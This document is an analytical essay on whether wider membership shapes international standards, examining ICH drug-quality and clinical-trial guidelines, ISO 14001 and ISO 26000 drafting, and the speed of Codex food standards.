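Berman searched the medical and economic literature for the effects of two ICH guidelines. The first, Q7, dates from November 2000 and covers good manufacturing practice, including store-room temperatures, staff training and the written record that a factory must keep of each production step. ICH intended its guidelines for new drugs, but regulators also applied the quality guidelines to generics, which are most of what factories in poor countries make.

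Many small factories could not afford the necessary rebuilding. In Romania, the researcher Tim Reed found during fieldwork that the rules had forced local producers to close. In India, under pressure from WHO, the authorities shut down public vaccine makers that had operated for decades and supplied most of the national immunisation programme. Many of their problems were in their paperwork. China told every drug maker to obtain a certificate by late 2004 or close, which encouraged mergers. In Nepal, local firms kept their factories but lost their biggest potential customer, because foreign aid pays for much of the health programme and aid agencies buy only from certified producers.

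The gains went to companies that already met the rules or could afford to. These included Western multinationals, but also large Indian generic makers, which used their certificates to sell abroad. Berman also credits ICH's guidelines with improving the scientific and regulatory skills of countries that adopted them, including non-members.

The second guideline, E6 on good clinical practice, dates from 1996 and sets out how researchers must design, monitor, record and report trials on people. ICH wrote it for companies seeking approval for a new drug. The EU then used a 2001 directive to make it law for nearly all drug trials, including those in which university researchers compare existing treatments. Europe's largest independent cancer research network started 38 trials in 2001, 19 in 2004 and seven in 2005. Its costs rose by 85 per cent, and each trial took five months longer to start.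 Other researchers reported that the paperwork discouraged trials of treatments for malaria and other diseases of poor countries. These trials have small budgets and little commercial value.

Berman concludes that both sets of effects result from ICH's governance. Its members benefited most, while people without a seat bore most of the burden.

### How much of this membership explains

Berman's evidence that the rules raised costs and hurt small producers most is fairly strong. The link to membership is weaker, because the losses did not track membership. European university researchers lost although Europe was a founder, and big Indian generic makers gained although India had no seat. She counts the researchers as non-members because only regulators and drug companies sat in ICH. That is reasonable, but it means the divide was between large companies and everyone else, in rich countries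 as well as poor ones. Admitting more governments would not necessarily have helped the people who lost, since India might well have sent officials who wanted to help its exporters.

Strict manufacturing rules would probably have spread even without ICH. WHO's rules had been moving towards the American ones since 1969, two decades before ICH existed. The share of medicines that Romania made at home had been falling since the early 1990s, before the manufacturing guideline, and the rules reached Romania through its application to join the EU. The European cancer network's number of trials had already halved by 2004, when EU countries had to begin applying the directive, so the directive may not account for the whole decline.

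Other problems came from how governments used the guidelines. The EU chose to apply a guideline written for commercial trials to university trials. Many developing countries adopted the manufacturing rules but did not enforce them, sometimes deliberately, to protect local industry or keep medicines cheap. Their small producers survived, but in some cases lax enforcement led to poor-quality drugs. Berman cites an estimate that India's small, lightly inspected factories are responsible for about 35 per cent of Asia's substandard and counterfeit drugs.

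WHO officials thought that ICH's quality rules were stricter than safety required for generics, and that losing cheap medicines would harm patients more than a slightly lower standard would. Berman looked for evidence that patients lost access after factories closed and found none, although few people seem to have investigated. The study does not compare ICH's texts with drafts or rules that a wider group might have written. It shows that poorer producers paid more, but not whether their governments would have asked for something different if they had had a seat.

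### Shelf life in four climates

Governments outside the council did write their own version of one standard, on testing how long medicines keep. Before a company can sell a medicine, it has to store samples at a fixed temperature and humidity, test them every few months, and set the shelf life from the results. A tablet that lasts two years in cool, dry storage may break down much sooner in a tropical pharmacy without air conditioning. How demanding the standard is therefore depends on the temperature and humidity it requires.

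Regulators divide the world into four climatic zones for drug stability testing. Zones I and II are temperate and subtropical, Zone III is hot and dry, and Zone IV is hot and humid. The United States, the EU and Japan all fall in Zones I and II, and ICH's main stability guideline covered only those zones. Its long-term test ran at 25°C and 60 per cent relative humidity, which means the air held 60 per cent of the water vapour it could hold at that temperature.

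A supplement, Q1F, extended the guideline to the hotter zones. According to ICH's *Stability Data Package for Registration Applications in Climatic Zones III and IV* (2003), companies should store samples at 30°C and 65 per cent relative humidity and have at least 12 months of results when applying for approval. They should also run a six-month accelerated test at 40°C and 75 per cent. If a product failed the long-term test, the company could shorten its shelf life, use better packaging or add warnings to the label.

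ICH adopted the supplement on 6 February 2003 and recommended it to the regulators of the EU, Japan and the United States, none of which has territory in Zone III or IV under this classification. Those regulators had also run the formal public consultation. The supplement still mattered to drug companies in the three regions, which wanted one set of test results they could use for exports to every hot country.

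### A survey without objections

While ICH was drafting Q1F, WHO surveyed its member states about using 30°C and 65 per cent relative humidity as the condition for hot and humid regions. They raised no significant objections, which ICH took as agreement, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Explanatory Note on the Withdrawal of ICH Q1F from the ICH Website* (2006). After "new calculations and discussions", however, some countries in Zone IV decided they wanted a larger safety margin. Several countries and regions revised their own guidelines to use conditions of up to 30°C and 75 per cent.

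At 30°C, a cubic metre of air can hold about 30 grams of water vapour. It holds roughly 20 grams at 65 per cent humidity and roughly 23 at 75 per cent, so the disputed ten percentage points add about 15 per cent more water vapour. The standard test for temperate countries, at 25°C and 60 per cent, has only about 14 grams.

The effect on a medicine can be larger than 15 per cent, because moisture enters a plastic pack at a rate that depends on the difference in humidity between the air outside and inside. In an invented example, the air in a tablet's pack starts at 20 per cent relative humidity, and the tablet spoils when the humidity in the pack reaches 50 per cent. In a chamber at 65 per cent, the difference falls from 45 points to 15 before the tablet spoils. In a chamber at 75 per cent, it falls from 55 points to 25, so water enters faster throughout. If the tablet absorbs water in proportion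 to the humidity around it, a pack that lasts 24 months in the first chamber lasts about 17 in the second.

The stricter humidity test matters mainly for tablets in ordinary plastic blisters. Sealed glass and blisters made wholly of aluminium foil keep water out, so a medicine in them passes or fails regardless of humidity. ICH's drafters knew that plastic blisters were a weak point, and they recommended an extra test at 80 per cent humidity, though only at 25°C, for tablets sold in them in the wettest parts of Zone IV.

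ICH withdrew the supplement in June 2006 and left the conditions for Zones III and IV to the regions and WHO. The supplement was meant to reduce the number of different tests, which it could no longer do once several countries had set their own. Regulators in the ICH countries also agreed to accept results at 30°C and 75 per cent humidity from any company that preferred the harsher test. Countries with no seat or vote in ICH had thus changed what its regulators would accept. They could do so because they controlled entry to their own markets.

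This result runs against the club-first argument, in which latecomers loosen the strict rules of committed founders. Here the founders set the milder storage condition, and countries outside the council wanted a harsher one. The result also complicates Berman's account of rich countries imposing costly rules on poor ones, because governments in hot countries chose stricter storage tests even though these raise costs for local manufacturers as well as importers.

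The WHO survey shows that a consultation may reveal little. WHO surveyed countries at one point in the drafting, and those that had not done the calculations had little basis for objecting. Codex also treats silence as acceptance, but a member that stays silent can still object at a later step or record a reservation. After the WHO survey, a country that changed its mind could only adopt a different national rule.

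Membership might not have produced a better guideline in 2003, though. A regulator from a humid country would still have needed the calculations, which the note describes as new. The best argument for a seat is that experts who meet repeatedly to discuss one table of conditions have more reason to do the calculations than an official who answers a questionnaire. ICH decided by consensus, so a single member with the figures could probably have delayed the text until the others addressed them.

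### The opening of 2015

At a meeting in Lisbon in November 2014, ICH agreed to set up an assembly where regulators from outside the founding regions could sit. Before the meeting, the Japanese publisher Jiho had asked whether a more open ICH could keep its three-way leadership, and by May 2015 it expected Brazil and China to be among the new members. In October 2015, ICH became an association under Swiss law, invited regulators around the world to take part, and made it possible to include more branches of industry, according to the trade news item *ICH announces organisational changes*. The founders kept a privileged place on the Management Committee, which steers the work between assemblies. Swissmedic's *International Council for Harmonisation (ICH)* records that the Swiss regulator also gained a standing seat there.

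New members can be elected to the ICH Management Committee, as Brazil's regulator has been. The regulator expected this to give it more say in international guidelines, according to Citeline's *Brazilian Regulator Wins Place On ICH Management Committee*.

The council's membership has grown slowly but steadily, from 21 members and 37 observers (Swissmedic, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, 2023) to 25 members and 43 observers (Swissmedic, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, 2026). Notices from the meetings in between give the intermediate counts.

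| Assembly | Members | Observers | Who joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 21 | 37 | Hong Kong as an observer |
| June 2024 | 23 | 35 | Argentina and Jordan as members |
| May 2025 | 23 | 41 | El Salvador, Kuwait and Paraguay as observers |
| November 2025 | 25 | 41 | Nigeria and South Africa as members, the Dominican Republic and the Philippines as observers |
| June 2026 | 25 | 43 | New Zealand and Pakistan as observers |

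ICH's 25 members include industry associations as well as regulators. All four regulators that became members in this period are from middle-income countries. Including its observers, ICH is a little over a third the size of Codex.

Before joining ICH, a regulator must apply the core guidelines Q1 on stability, Q7 on manufacturing and E6 on clinical trials, according to SBE News (2025), a Nigerian outlet that covered Nigeria's admission. This requirement had little effect on storage tests because ICH had withdrawn the supplement for hot climates. A regulator in a humid country could adopt the rest of the stability guideline, keep its own test at 75 per cent humidity, and join.

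### A stability guideline for every climate

ICH has completely rewritten the stability guideline. It released a draft in April 2025 and adopted the final text at its Prague assembly in November 2026. *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* (2026), from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that ICH published the final version on 26 November with several changes from the draft.

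The draft, which the FDA issued as *Q1 Stability Testing of Drug Substances and Drug Products* (2025), replaces the whole earlier series, including the supplement that ICH had withdrawn. Its storage section covers all four zones and divides Zone IV into IVa and the more humid IVb. The table compares the draft's long-term conditions for medicines kept at room temperature with those of 2003.

| Climatic zone | ICH guidelines in 2003 | ICH draft of 2025 |
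|---|---|---|
| I and II | 25°C/60%, or 30°C/65% | 25°C/60%, 30°C/65% or 30°C/75% |
| III (hot and dry) | 30°C/65% | 30°C/35%, 30°C/65% or 30°C/75% |
| IVa (hot and humid) | 30°C/65% | 30°C/65% or 30°C/75% |
| IVb (hot and very humid) | 30°C/65% | 30°C/75% |

In Zone IVb the test has become harsher, and its only condition is the one that hot countries had chosen for themselves by 2006. In Zone III companies gained a milder option for medicines that moisture damages, since air at 35 per cent humidity holds little more than half as much water as air at 65. But water-based medicines in plastic containers lose water through the walls about 1.9 times as fast at 35 per cent as at 65, so under the draft companies must test them in dry air, as they had to in 2003.

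A company can also run a single study at 30°C and 75 per cent relative humidity and use it in all four zones. If its product fails, it can test under the conditions for the zone where it plans to sell, shorten the shelf life, or change the packaging or recipe. Requirements may still differ between regions, because a note under the draft's table of conditions allows for harsher regional ones.

The guideline changed in content and, for the most humid countries, in strictness. This fits the account in which a body handles differences among its members by writing different levels into one text. It is harder to show that new members caused the change, though the timing is suggestive. ICH gave up on covering hot climates when its membership was restricted and took them on again after admitting regulators from hot countries, and Brazil's regulator was already a member when the revision began. The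 draft released for public comment already covered every zone, so the decision to cover them all was made inside ICH, where new members could take part.

The published reasons for the revision are different, though. The FDA Group, a consultancy, traces it to an ICH discussion group on quality, which ranked stability among the highest priorities in November 2020. Ermer (2025), in *The Draft ICH Q1 Guideline*, dates the decision to 2022 and gives two motives. ICH wanted to add methods that had come into use since the early 2000s, such as formal risk assessment and monitoring a product's quality for as long as it is on sale, and to merge a scattered set of guidelines into one. Neither account mentions pressure from new members. According to the trade article *New ICH Q1 Draft Guideline* (2025), the draft includes all climatic zones to support global harmonisation. The founders would also have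 reason to want this, since their companies sell in hot countries and would rather run one study than several.

The 75 per cent figure clearly did not result from the wider membership. Countries had chosen it nearly ten years before ICH opened its membership, and by 2006 the founders already accepted test results at that level. New members may have made it awkward to leave their climates out again, and perhaps supplied experience with the harsher test. Most likely, countries outside ICH set the number through their own laws, and ICH wrote it into the common text after some of them had joined.

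### The clinical trial rules

The clinical practice guideline provides a check on this reading, because it also changed after 2015 and the demand for change is easier to trace. ICH adopted the third revision, E6(R3), in January 2025, according to GMP Publishing. In June 2026 it added a second annex on applying the principles to different kinds of trial. According to RAPS's *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*, these include decentralised trials, in which patients take part partly from home or a local clinic, and pragmatic trials, which test treatments in ordinary care. The annex also covers data that doctors and hospitals collect in their normal work.

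University researchers, who run many pragmatic trials, had long complained about the old guideline. In 2003 an article in *The Lancet* predicted the death of academic clinical trials. Berman collected similar complaints from the following years, most of them about the EU directive. The critics accepted the need for good practice but objected that a trial of a drug with decades of safe use needed nearly as much monitoring and record-keeping as the first test of a new substance in people. In 2010 Trudie Lang, Nicholas White and colleagues argued that researchers needed simpler trials in places with few resources. In 2011 Lang, Phaik Yeong Cheah and White called for sensible global guidelines, also in *The Lancet*.

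All this happened before ICH admitted any new regulators. New members were not needed to raise the problem, and the loudest critics worked in countries whose regulators had belonged to ICH from the start. These critics also had other ways to apply pressure. By 2012 the EU's health commissioner, John Dalli, was conceding that trial rules had to take account of what academic sponsors could afford, and the European Commission was preparing to replace the directive. Drug companies, too, stood to gain from rules that accommodated trials in patients' homes and data from routine care.

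The revision would probably have been much the same without the newer member countries, because pressure from critics inside the founding countries and companies' interest in new trial methods are enough to explain it. Regulators from the newer members may have supported it in the drafting groups, and researchers in their countries should benefit if the annex makes cheap trials easier to run.

Newcomers were also poorly placed to lead the criticism. A regulator that thought E6 too burdensome for malaria treatment trials in its own country would have had to impose it on researchers there before it could join and argue for lighter rules.

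## Environmental management and social responsibility standards at ISO

Berman's main objection to ICH was that only regulators and drug companies had seats on it. ISO's committees have faced a similar complaint, and ISO tried to answer it when it set up the group that wrote ISO 26000, its 2010 standard on social responsibility. ISO decided beforehand which interests should take part and paired a rich country with a poorer one in the leadership. An ordinary committee of national delegations had written ISO 14001, the 1996 standard on environmental management. The two subjects differ too much for a comparison to isolate the effect of participation. But ISO made the drafting papers of ISO 26000 public, so outsiders can compare some of what people asked for with the final standard.

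### Who sat on the environmental committee

ISO 14001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. The organisation must adopt a policy, choose targets, assign people and money, check the results and correct failures. The standard sets no limit on pollution. An independent certifier can audit the organisation and issue a certificate. SOMO's *The ISO Working Group on Social Responsibility* (2007), a briefing for campaign groups, reports that about 110,000 sites had one by early 2007. ISO and the IEC later used the same certifiable design for AI in ISO/IEC 42001.

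In *Who Develops ISO Standards?*, Morikawa and Morrison (2004) used attendance lists to count who came to the environmental committee's annual meetings between 1997 and 2003.

| Region | Share of the committee's participating members | Share of people at its annual meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 30% | 43% |
| Western Europe | 23% | 28% |
| Central and South America | 16% | 7% |
| Africa | 15% | 3% |
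| Central and Eastern Europe | 9% | 2% |
| North America | 4% | 12% |
| Oceania | 3% | 2% |

Africa had eleven member countries on the committee and North America had three, but North America sent about four times as many people. Asia's share of attendance is probably inflated, because Asian countries hosted four of the seven meetings.

Morikawa and Morrison also sorted 2,560 participants by employer. Industry supplied 32 per cent, standards bodies 21 per cent, consultants and certifiers 18 per cent, governments 10 per cent and NGOs 3 per cent. Standards bodies, consultants and certifiers together made up almost 40 per cent, more than the companies that were supposed to use the standards. Morikawa and Morrison describe them as groups that thrive on standards-related business. That is fair to certifiers, who earn more from a standard that calls for audits, but less fair to the standards bodies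 of poorer regions, which supplied most of their regions' delegates, probably because few local firms could afford to go.

Figures like these support the criticism that poorer countries received a rule they had not shaped. But the count begins in 1997, a year after ISO published ISO 14001, so it shows who attended while the committee wrote the rest of the series and prepared the 2004 edition, not who wrote the original. The first drafters were probably no more balanced, since Morikawa and Morrison found the same pattern across ISO's 188 active committees. Africa and Latin America had 44 per cent of ISO's full members but, on average, 7 per cent of a committee's participating members.

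The criticism also depends on what the missing countries would have changed. ISO 14001 lets firms choose their own targets, so it set no limit that a poor country could have loosened. The burden is more likely to be proving compliance. Diller (2012), in *Private Standardization in Public International Lawmaking*, cites an International Labour Organization (ILO) report that some firms in developing countries had trouble getting access to recognised certifiers. With more delegates, those countries might have pressed for cheaper proof of compliance without seeking to change the requirements.

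### A drafting group built for balance

ISO's consumer committee raised the idea of a social responsibility standard in 2001. An invited advisory group studied it, and in June 2004 ISO's technical board agreed to go ahead. The drafting group first met in Brazil in March 2005, held eight plenary meetings, and finished in time for publication in November 2010. Its organisers departed from ISO's usual practice in several ways:

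- Brazil and Sweden led the group jointly, and the same pairing of a developing with a developed country applied to other leadership posts.
- Experts belonged to one of six groups: industry, government, consumers, labour, NGOs, and a mixed group for services, research and others. Each national standards body could nominate up to six experts and had to try to find one from each group.
- A trust fund paid for people from under-represented groups and regions. Donors included the Finnish government, Swedish and Norwegian aid agencies, and companies such as Sony and Petrobras.
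- ISO signed an agreement with the ILO, the United Nations agency for labour standards. It required the text to be consistent with ILO standards and gave the ILO's comments a direct route to ISO's voting members.

In January 2007 the group had 355 experts from more than 72 countries, and SOMO reported that experts from developing countries outnumbered the others. By 2010 it had experts from 99 countries and 42 international organisations, according to ANSI's *ISO 26000 Final Draft International Standard on Social Responsibility Now Available* (2010). Diller puts the final number of experts at about 450.

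The balance was weaker in practice. National standards bodies chose the experts, and the International Organisation of Employers complained that many had hardly consulted the groups concerned. Guertler and Schneider's *Can ISO, in its current form, be an organization for societal standards?* (2009) reports that in November 2009 only 26 of 80 national delegations included all six groups, and 42 had nobody from labour. Guertler and Schneider came from the business side and thought ISO should stay out of social questions, but they print the count country by country. The first chair worked for the Brazilian paper maker Suzano, and the first vice-chair worked for Volvo.

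Language also limited what delegates from developing countries could do, even though they were the majority. Volunteers translated key documents into French, Spanish, Arabic, Russian and German, but the meetings were held in English. SOMO considered this one of the main flaws because many delegates from developing countries could not follow the discussion or speak fast enough to make themselves heard.

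### What happened to 2,052 comments

In *Stakeholders' Influence and Contribution to Social Standards Development*, Balzarova and Castka (2012) tested whether some groups got their way more than others. They checked how each of the 2,052 comments on an early working draft from 2006 affected the next draft. They coded a comment as accepted if the new draft adopted all or most of it, not accepted if the drafters rejected all or most of it, and neutral if it had a partial effect or asked for no change. Both researchers coded the same fifth of the comments, and their agreement score was 0.89, which is high for this kind of work.

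| Group | People in the drafting group, February 2007 | Comments | Accepted | Share accepted | Share not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 91 | 683 | 186 | 27% | 19% |
| Government | 67 | 201 | 47 | 23% | 19% |
| Consumers | 41 | 250 | 74 | 30% | 24% |
| Labour | 25 | 89 | 25 | 28% | 18% |
| NGOs | 63 | 264 | 65 | 25% | 14% |
| Services, research and others | 77 | 236 | 69 | 29% | 20% |

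Another 429 comments came from national committees or from all the groups jointly, and drafters accepted 22 per cent of them. The rows add up to slightly more than 2,052 because Balzarova and Castka counted a shared comment once for each group that made it.

Balzarova and Castka summarised each group's success in a coefficient that runs from -1, if drafters reject everything, to 1, if they accept everything. When a group has more comments accepted than rejected, the coefficient is the number accepted, times the surplus of accepted over rejected comments, divided by the square of the total. For labour, that is 25 × 9 ÷ 89², or about 0.03. Every group scored between 0.01 and 0.03, and they found no significant difference between the groups. The raw shares differ by a few percentage points, and gaps that small could easily arise by chance.

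Industry nonetheless had 186 comments accepted, compared with 25 for labour, because it submitted far more. It made up 25 per cent of the participants but sent in almost a third of the comments. Balzarova and Castka conclude that this volume made industry the most influential group. Companies could spare staff to review drafts clause by clause, and they had more to lose from a burdensome text.

The conclusion about volume is plausible, but the method measures influence fairly crudely. A comment that supported existing wording counted as accepted if the wording survived. More than half of the comments proposed improvements to the text, often small matters of clarity or length, and deleting a repetition counted as much as adding a chapter. Industry lost some of the larger disputes. The standard covers how organisations govern themselves, as NGOs wanted, although industry wanted the subject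 left out. Industry also failed to replace "supply chains" with the vaguer "sphere of influence".

Industry was not always united either. When the drafters offered three versions of the opening clause, industry's comments split almost equally between them. Later, according to *Opinions of other organizations*, on Guertler's website, a European association of small businesses opposed the 2009 draft because it thought small firms could not use it.

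Acceptance rates also don't measure influence exerted outside written comments. Labour representatives wrote the fewest comments, but they could cite the ILO agreement whenever a draft departed from international labour standards. The drafters mostly rejected proposals to reopen matters ISO had settled before the group first met, so those who had shaped the terms of reference had little need to comment. The study also covers only one round, and some proposals that failed in 2006 succeeded later.

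Most importantly for poorer countries, Balzarova and Castka sorted comments by type of interest and not by country, so experts from a Kenyan and a German trade union both count as labour. Their results suggest that drafters treated submitted comments from NGOs and companies fairly evenly, but the study gives no acceptance rate for developing countries.

### Wider subjects, no certificate

ISO 26000 covers seven subjects: how an organisation governs itself, human rights, labour practices, the environment, fair operating practices, consumer issues and involvement in the community. It also recommends results, such as avoiding discrimination, whereas ISO 14001 leaves the choice of results to the organisation. But ISO 26000 is guidance, and an auditor can refuse a firm a certificate for missing a requirement but not for ignoring a recommendation. One industry comment proposed weakening even the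 recommendations by replacing "should" with "could".

ISO ruled out certification before the group of 99 countries existed, so the timing does not suggest that a group that broad could agree only on a weak standard. The advisory group of 2003 and 2004 had only 21 seats, and its discussions showed sharp disagreement between interests about certification. In June 2004 ISO's technical board decided that the subject was too complex and fast-changing to harmonise what organisations should commit to. Under the formal proposal that October, the standard was not for certification, regulation or contracts. Of the 37 participating members that replied, 29 voted for the proposal and 4 against.

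Poorer countries probably had little to do with the decision. The advisory group's African members missed more than half of its face-to-face meetings, according to Morikawa and Morrison, and neither Diller nor Balzarova and Castka attribute the choice to developing countries. The record of the drafting is clearer about who wanted what:

- Consumer representatives asked for outside certification or some other check, because they wanted firms to honour the claims they made.
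- Industry opposed certification and asked for an explicit statement that the standard was voluntary. Some of its experts also fought the use of any language from management standards such as ISO 14001.
- Labour mainly wanted the text to separate voluntary schemes from governments' own instruments, so that companies could not treat the two as equivalent.
- Some consultants and certifiers hoped for the kind of business that ISO 14001 had brought them. ISO's rules of September 2005 excluded firms selling such services from the stakeholder groups, but by then it had already ruled out certification.

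Balzarova and Castka think that dropping certification attracted some NGOs that would otherwise have stayed away, but SOMO found many others sceptical because the standard could not be used for certification. The sceptics also objected that ISO had widened the subject from companies to all organisations, including churches and universities. Diller reports that one stated reason for the wider scope was to keep NGOs from capturing the standard as a tool for holding companies to account. WWF International and Amnesty International's British section both took part and later withdrew.

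The strongest opposition to certification therefore came from industry, which already had a firm place in ISO. Broader participation mattered mainly because ISO needed a text that industry, unions and NGOs would all agree to work on. The need for such agreement does not always lead to guidance rather than a certifiable standard. The Forest Stewardship Council, founded by NGOs and companies, sets standards that certifiers audit against, but it covers one industry and only people who wanted such a scheme joined. ISO tried to cover every organisation in the world while keeping the support of its existing members.

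Henriques (2012) argues in *Standards for change?* that the lack of a certificate limits ISO 26000's appeal to companies and makes its use hard to measure. Henriques also credits the standard with making a broader idea of corporate responsibility respectable, one that includes sustainable development and people other than shareholders. Few ISO 14001 auditors would need to take a view on these subjects.

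### The countries that voted no

Any country could still vote against the text. India, China, Indonesia and Malaysia opposed the 2009 committee draft, according to *CD voting results*, also on Guertler's website, which had carried a forecast that developing countries would be in favour. In February 2010, 18 of the 78 national bodies that cast a vote on the next draft opposed it. That was 23 per cent, just under the quarter needed to block it, and the draft would have failed if two more bodies had switched from yes to no. Nearly all the Arab members voted no, along with China, Russia, Turkey and Vietnam. Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom abstained, and abstentions do not count.

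An NGO representative who had worked on the standard since 2003 described the objections for the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB). China disliked how pervasive human rights were in the text, saw a threat to its sovereignty, and lobbied other governments to vote no. India feared that buyers or governments would hold its firms to labour conditions they could not yet meet. The United States argued that governments could use such a broad standard to justify trade barriers.

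The drafters answered some of these concerns by altering a provision on discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation. Bahrain, Kuwait, Libya, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates then changed their votes from no to yes, as did China. This is the clearest example in the record of particular countries changing the text. The change made a human rights provision more acceptable to governments that had objected to it. Most of those governments were rich, so the example is weak evidence of what poor countries would do with more influence.

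The drafters also added a disclaimer that ISO 26000 is not an "international standard" for the purposes of WTO law and that nobody should use it as grounds for a legal claim. Canada, China, India and the United States had all worried about the effect on trade, so rich and poor countries were on the same side. The disclaimer probably weakened the standard more than the change for the Arab members did, because it removed the kind of legal pressure that leads governments to base their own rules on Codex limits.

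In the final ballot, which closed in September 2010, 93 per cent of the participating members that voted were in favour, and five national bodies voted no. India, one of the five, had also appealed against an annex listing private responsibility schemes, but ISO's technical board had dismissed the appeal. The United States and Luxembourg switched from yes to no. Diller gives no reason for Luxembourg's change. The American vote is consistent with the trade argument, which the disclaimer evidently had not settled.

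### Campaigners inside two ordinary committees

ISO 26000 was an exception, because most ISO committees make no special arrangements for consumers, unions or environmental groups. INTERNORM, a Swiss project that Graz and Hauert ran at the University of Lausanne from 2010 to 2014, tested what such groups could achieve on these committees if someone paid their costs. *Translating Technical Diplomacy* (Graz and Hauert 2019) describes how the project brought academics together with associations, most of which had never worked on standards, and joined the Swiss standards body for a reduced fee.

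The partners chose two committees, on nanotechnologies and on tourism services. The research team condensed hundreds of working papers into one-page summaries and brought in specialists, including a toxicologist. INTERNORM joined 11 expert groups, spent more than 45 days in ISO meetings and submitted over 150 comments. The Swiss committees forwarded all of them to ISO unchanged.

Participation by consumer groups had modest results. They wanted the definition of nanomaterials to depend on what a product contains, regardless of the producer's intention. The committee refused because earlier ISO documents had already used intention as a criterion. In adventure tourism, most consumer associations wanted to merge three standards on safety management, leaders' skills and information for clients. ISO's technical board said its rules and the groups' original mandate did not allow it. In both cases,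 money and expertise had enabled the groups to take part, but only after others had settled the framework.

A third dispute resembled the one over ISO 26000. A working group set out to write requirements for environmentally friendly hotels but ended up with guidelines after the hotel industry resisted. One industry representative called this resistance a "damage limitation strategy". Campaigners were pushing for a stricter text and established businesses for a looser one, so the loss of strictness cannot be attributed to the newcomers.

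Graz and Hauert were evaluating their own project, though they report its failures freely. It covered two subjects in one rich country, so its results may not carry over to a standards body in a poor one. INTERNORM did have some opportunities for influence. On one draft it was the only voting member of the Swiss committee, so its vote became Switzerland's. The hotel industry had left the Swiss tourism committee idle, and the standards body asked INTERNORM to run it. The associations declined because they feared that ISO would use their presence to make the standards seem more legitimate than the associations' influence justified.

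## Whether wider participation makes standards slower

ISO took almost six and a half years to produce ISO 26000, counting from its technical board's decision to go ahead, with 99 countries in the drafting group. The group's size may not explain the time taken, because small bodies can be slow too, and Codex has produced both very quick and very slow texts with nearly the same members. A Codex standard takes 4.2 years on average, according to an FAO and WHO figure that Wieck and Grant use as a benchmark, but limits for pesticides and food additives take much less time.

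| Text | Body | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on melamine | Codex | March 2009 | July 2010 | 1.3 |
| Hygiene guidance for melons | Codex | 2010 | 2012 | Under 2 |
| Sulphite limit for herbs and spices | Codex | 2004 | July 2006 | About 2 |
| Average Internet standard, 1993–2003 | Internet Engineering Task Force | First draft | Last revision | 2.1 |
| Stability testing of medicines | ICH | 2022 | November 2026 | About 4 |
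| ISO 26000 | ISO | June 2004 | November 2010 | 6.4 |
| Limits on cadmium in chocolate | Codex | July 2014 | December 2022 | 8.4 |
| Standard for fresh dates | Codex | About 2015 | November 2025 | 10 |
| Limits on zilpaterol | Codex | 2012 | 2023 | 11 |
| Limit on aflatoxins in ready-to-eat peanuts | Codex | 2014 | June 2025, abandoned | 11 |

These times are only roughly comparable, because each body starts the clock at a different point. One ICH guideline also can't show whether ICH slowed down after it opened its membership in 2015. For ISO, the World Bank estimates that each additional country on a committee adds about three days' delay. At that rate, a committee that grew from 30 countries to 60 would need about three more months, which is small next to the differences in the table. The estimate may even be too high, since contentious subjects probably attract more countries and also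 take longer.

### Five Codex cases

Wieck and Grant compared three texts that Codex finished quickly with two that it did not. All three quick ones followed a specific problem with a poorer country's exports:

- In 2004 EU inspectors found sulphur dioxide in cinnamon from Sri Lanka, and EU rules kept much of the crop out. In July 2006 Codex adopted a limit of 150 milligrams of sulphites per kilogram for herbs and spices, and the EU adopted the same limit later that year.
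- In 2008 milk powder from China turned out to contain melamine, an industrial chemical that someone had added deliberately. Contaminated products had reached 47 countries, and some governments responded with a limit of zero. FAO and WHO convened experts that December, and Codex had limits for unavoidable traces by July 2010.
- Also in 2008, nearly 60 people in North America fell ill with salmonella from melons that investigators traced to a firm in Honduras. Codex adopted hygiene guidance for melon growers and packers in 2012, less than two years after members proposed it.

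The slow cases, cadmium in chocolate and aflatoxins in ready-to-eat peanuts, had already taken about three times as long as the quick ones when Wieck and Grant wrote in 2021.

The Commission adopted the quick texts at what Codex calls Step 5/8, which skips the second round of comments and the committee's second reading. Committees usually meet annually, so this saves about a year and explains only a little of the gap. The shortcut is also partly a result of agreement. A committee recommends it when delegates have little left to argue about, and the Commission can refuse it if members still object, as it did for low-cocoa chocolate.

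Codex has 189 members and 246 observer organisations (Codex Alimentarius, 2026), and its membership has hardly changed in the past decade. The number of members therefore cannot explain why some texts took two years and others eight or more. The number of members that cared about each text might still matter. A limit on melamine did not threaten honest dairies, so few delegations had a reason to fight it. Cocoa and peanut growers cannot keep every trace of cadmium or aflatoxin out of their crops, and a small change in the limit determines whose crop gets through customs.

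The comparison has an obvious weakness because Wieck and Grant picked the cases to contrast quick standards with slow ones. They warn that five cases do not represent all of Codex's work. The quick texts were also of kinds that tend to be easier: an additive limit, a limit on an adulterant, and hygiene advice with no limit to argue over.

Wieck and Grant also looked at how much exporters gained from faster standards. After 2007, Sri Lanka's cinnamon exports to the EU grew by more than 10 per cent a year. Honduras's sales of cantaloupes and similar melons to the United States rose from $34 million in 2015 to $90 million in 2019. China's exports of liquid milk halved between 2007 and 2010 and had mostly recovered by 2018. It is hard to say how much of this Codex caused. Sri Lanka's cinnamon sales to the United States grew nearly as fast as those to the EU, where the rule had changed, and the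 jump in melon sales came four years after the guidance. Wieck and Grant add that some countries gain when Codex has no standard, because they can meet an importer's strict national rule and their competitors cannot.

### Eleven years on peanuts

India, which exported $447 million of peanuts in 2018, led the drafting of the peanut limit, and the main proposal barely changed in seven years. The limit failed for reasons other than rich importers outvoting poor exporters.

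In 2018 India's working group proposed a limit of 10 micrograms of aflatoxins per kilogram. *Codex Committee on Contaminants in Foods* (2018), a notice from INC, the nut trade's international association, reports that members could not agree whether to set it at 10 or 12. The committee kept 10 as a draft and called for new data so that its scientific advisers could reassess the risk in three years. In 2022 it put India and Senegal, another exporter, in charge of a new proposal. INC reports that their group asked members for measurements from 2019 onwards to show how well a Codex code of practice on preventing aflatoxins was working.

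By 2023 several governments said they could not send data until someone told them how to classify it. The committee responded with a two-year plan to define "ready-to-eat" first and discuss the limit afterwards, USDA reports. The definition mattered because a raw peanut may go straight to a shopper or to a factory for roasting, and most entries in the WHO database did not record which. In April 2024 the database's administrator concluded that nobody could compare the two groups, according to USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate on the 17th Session* (2024). The committee then borrowed its existing definition for tree nuts and asked for data again, this time going back to 2014.

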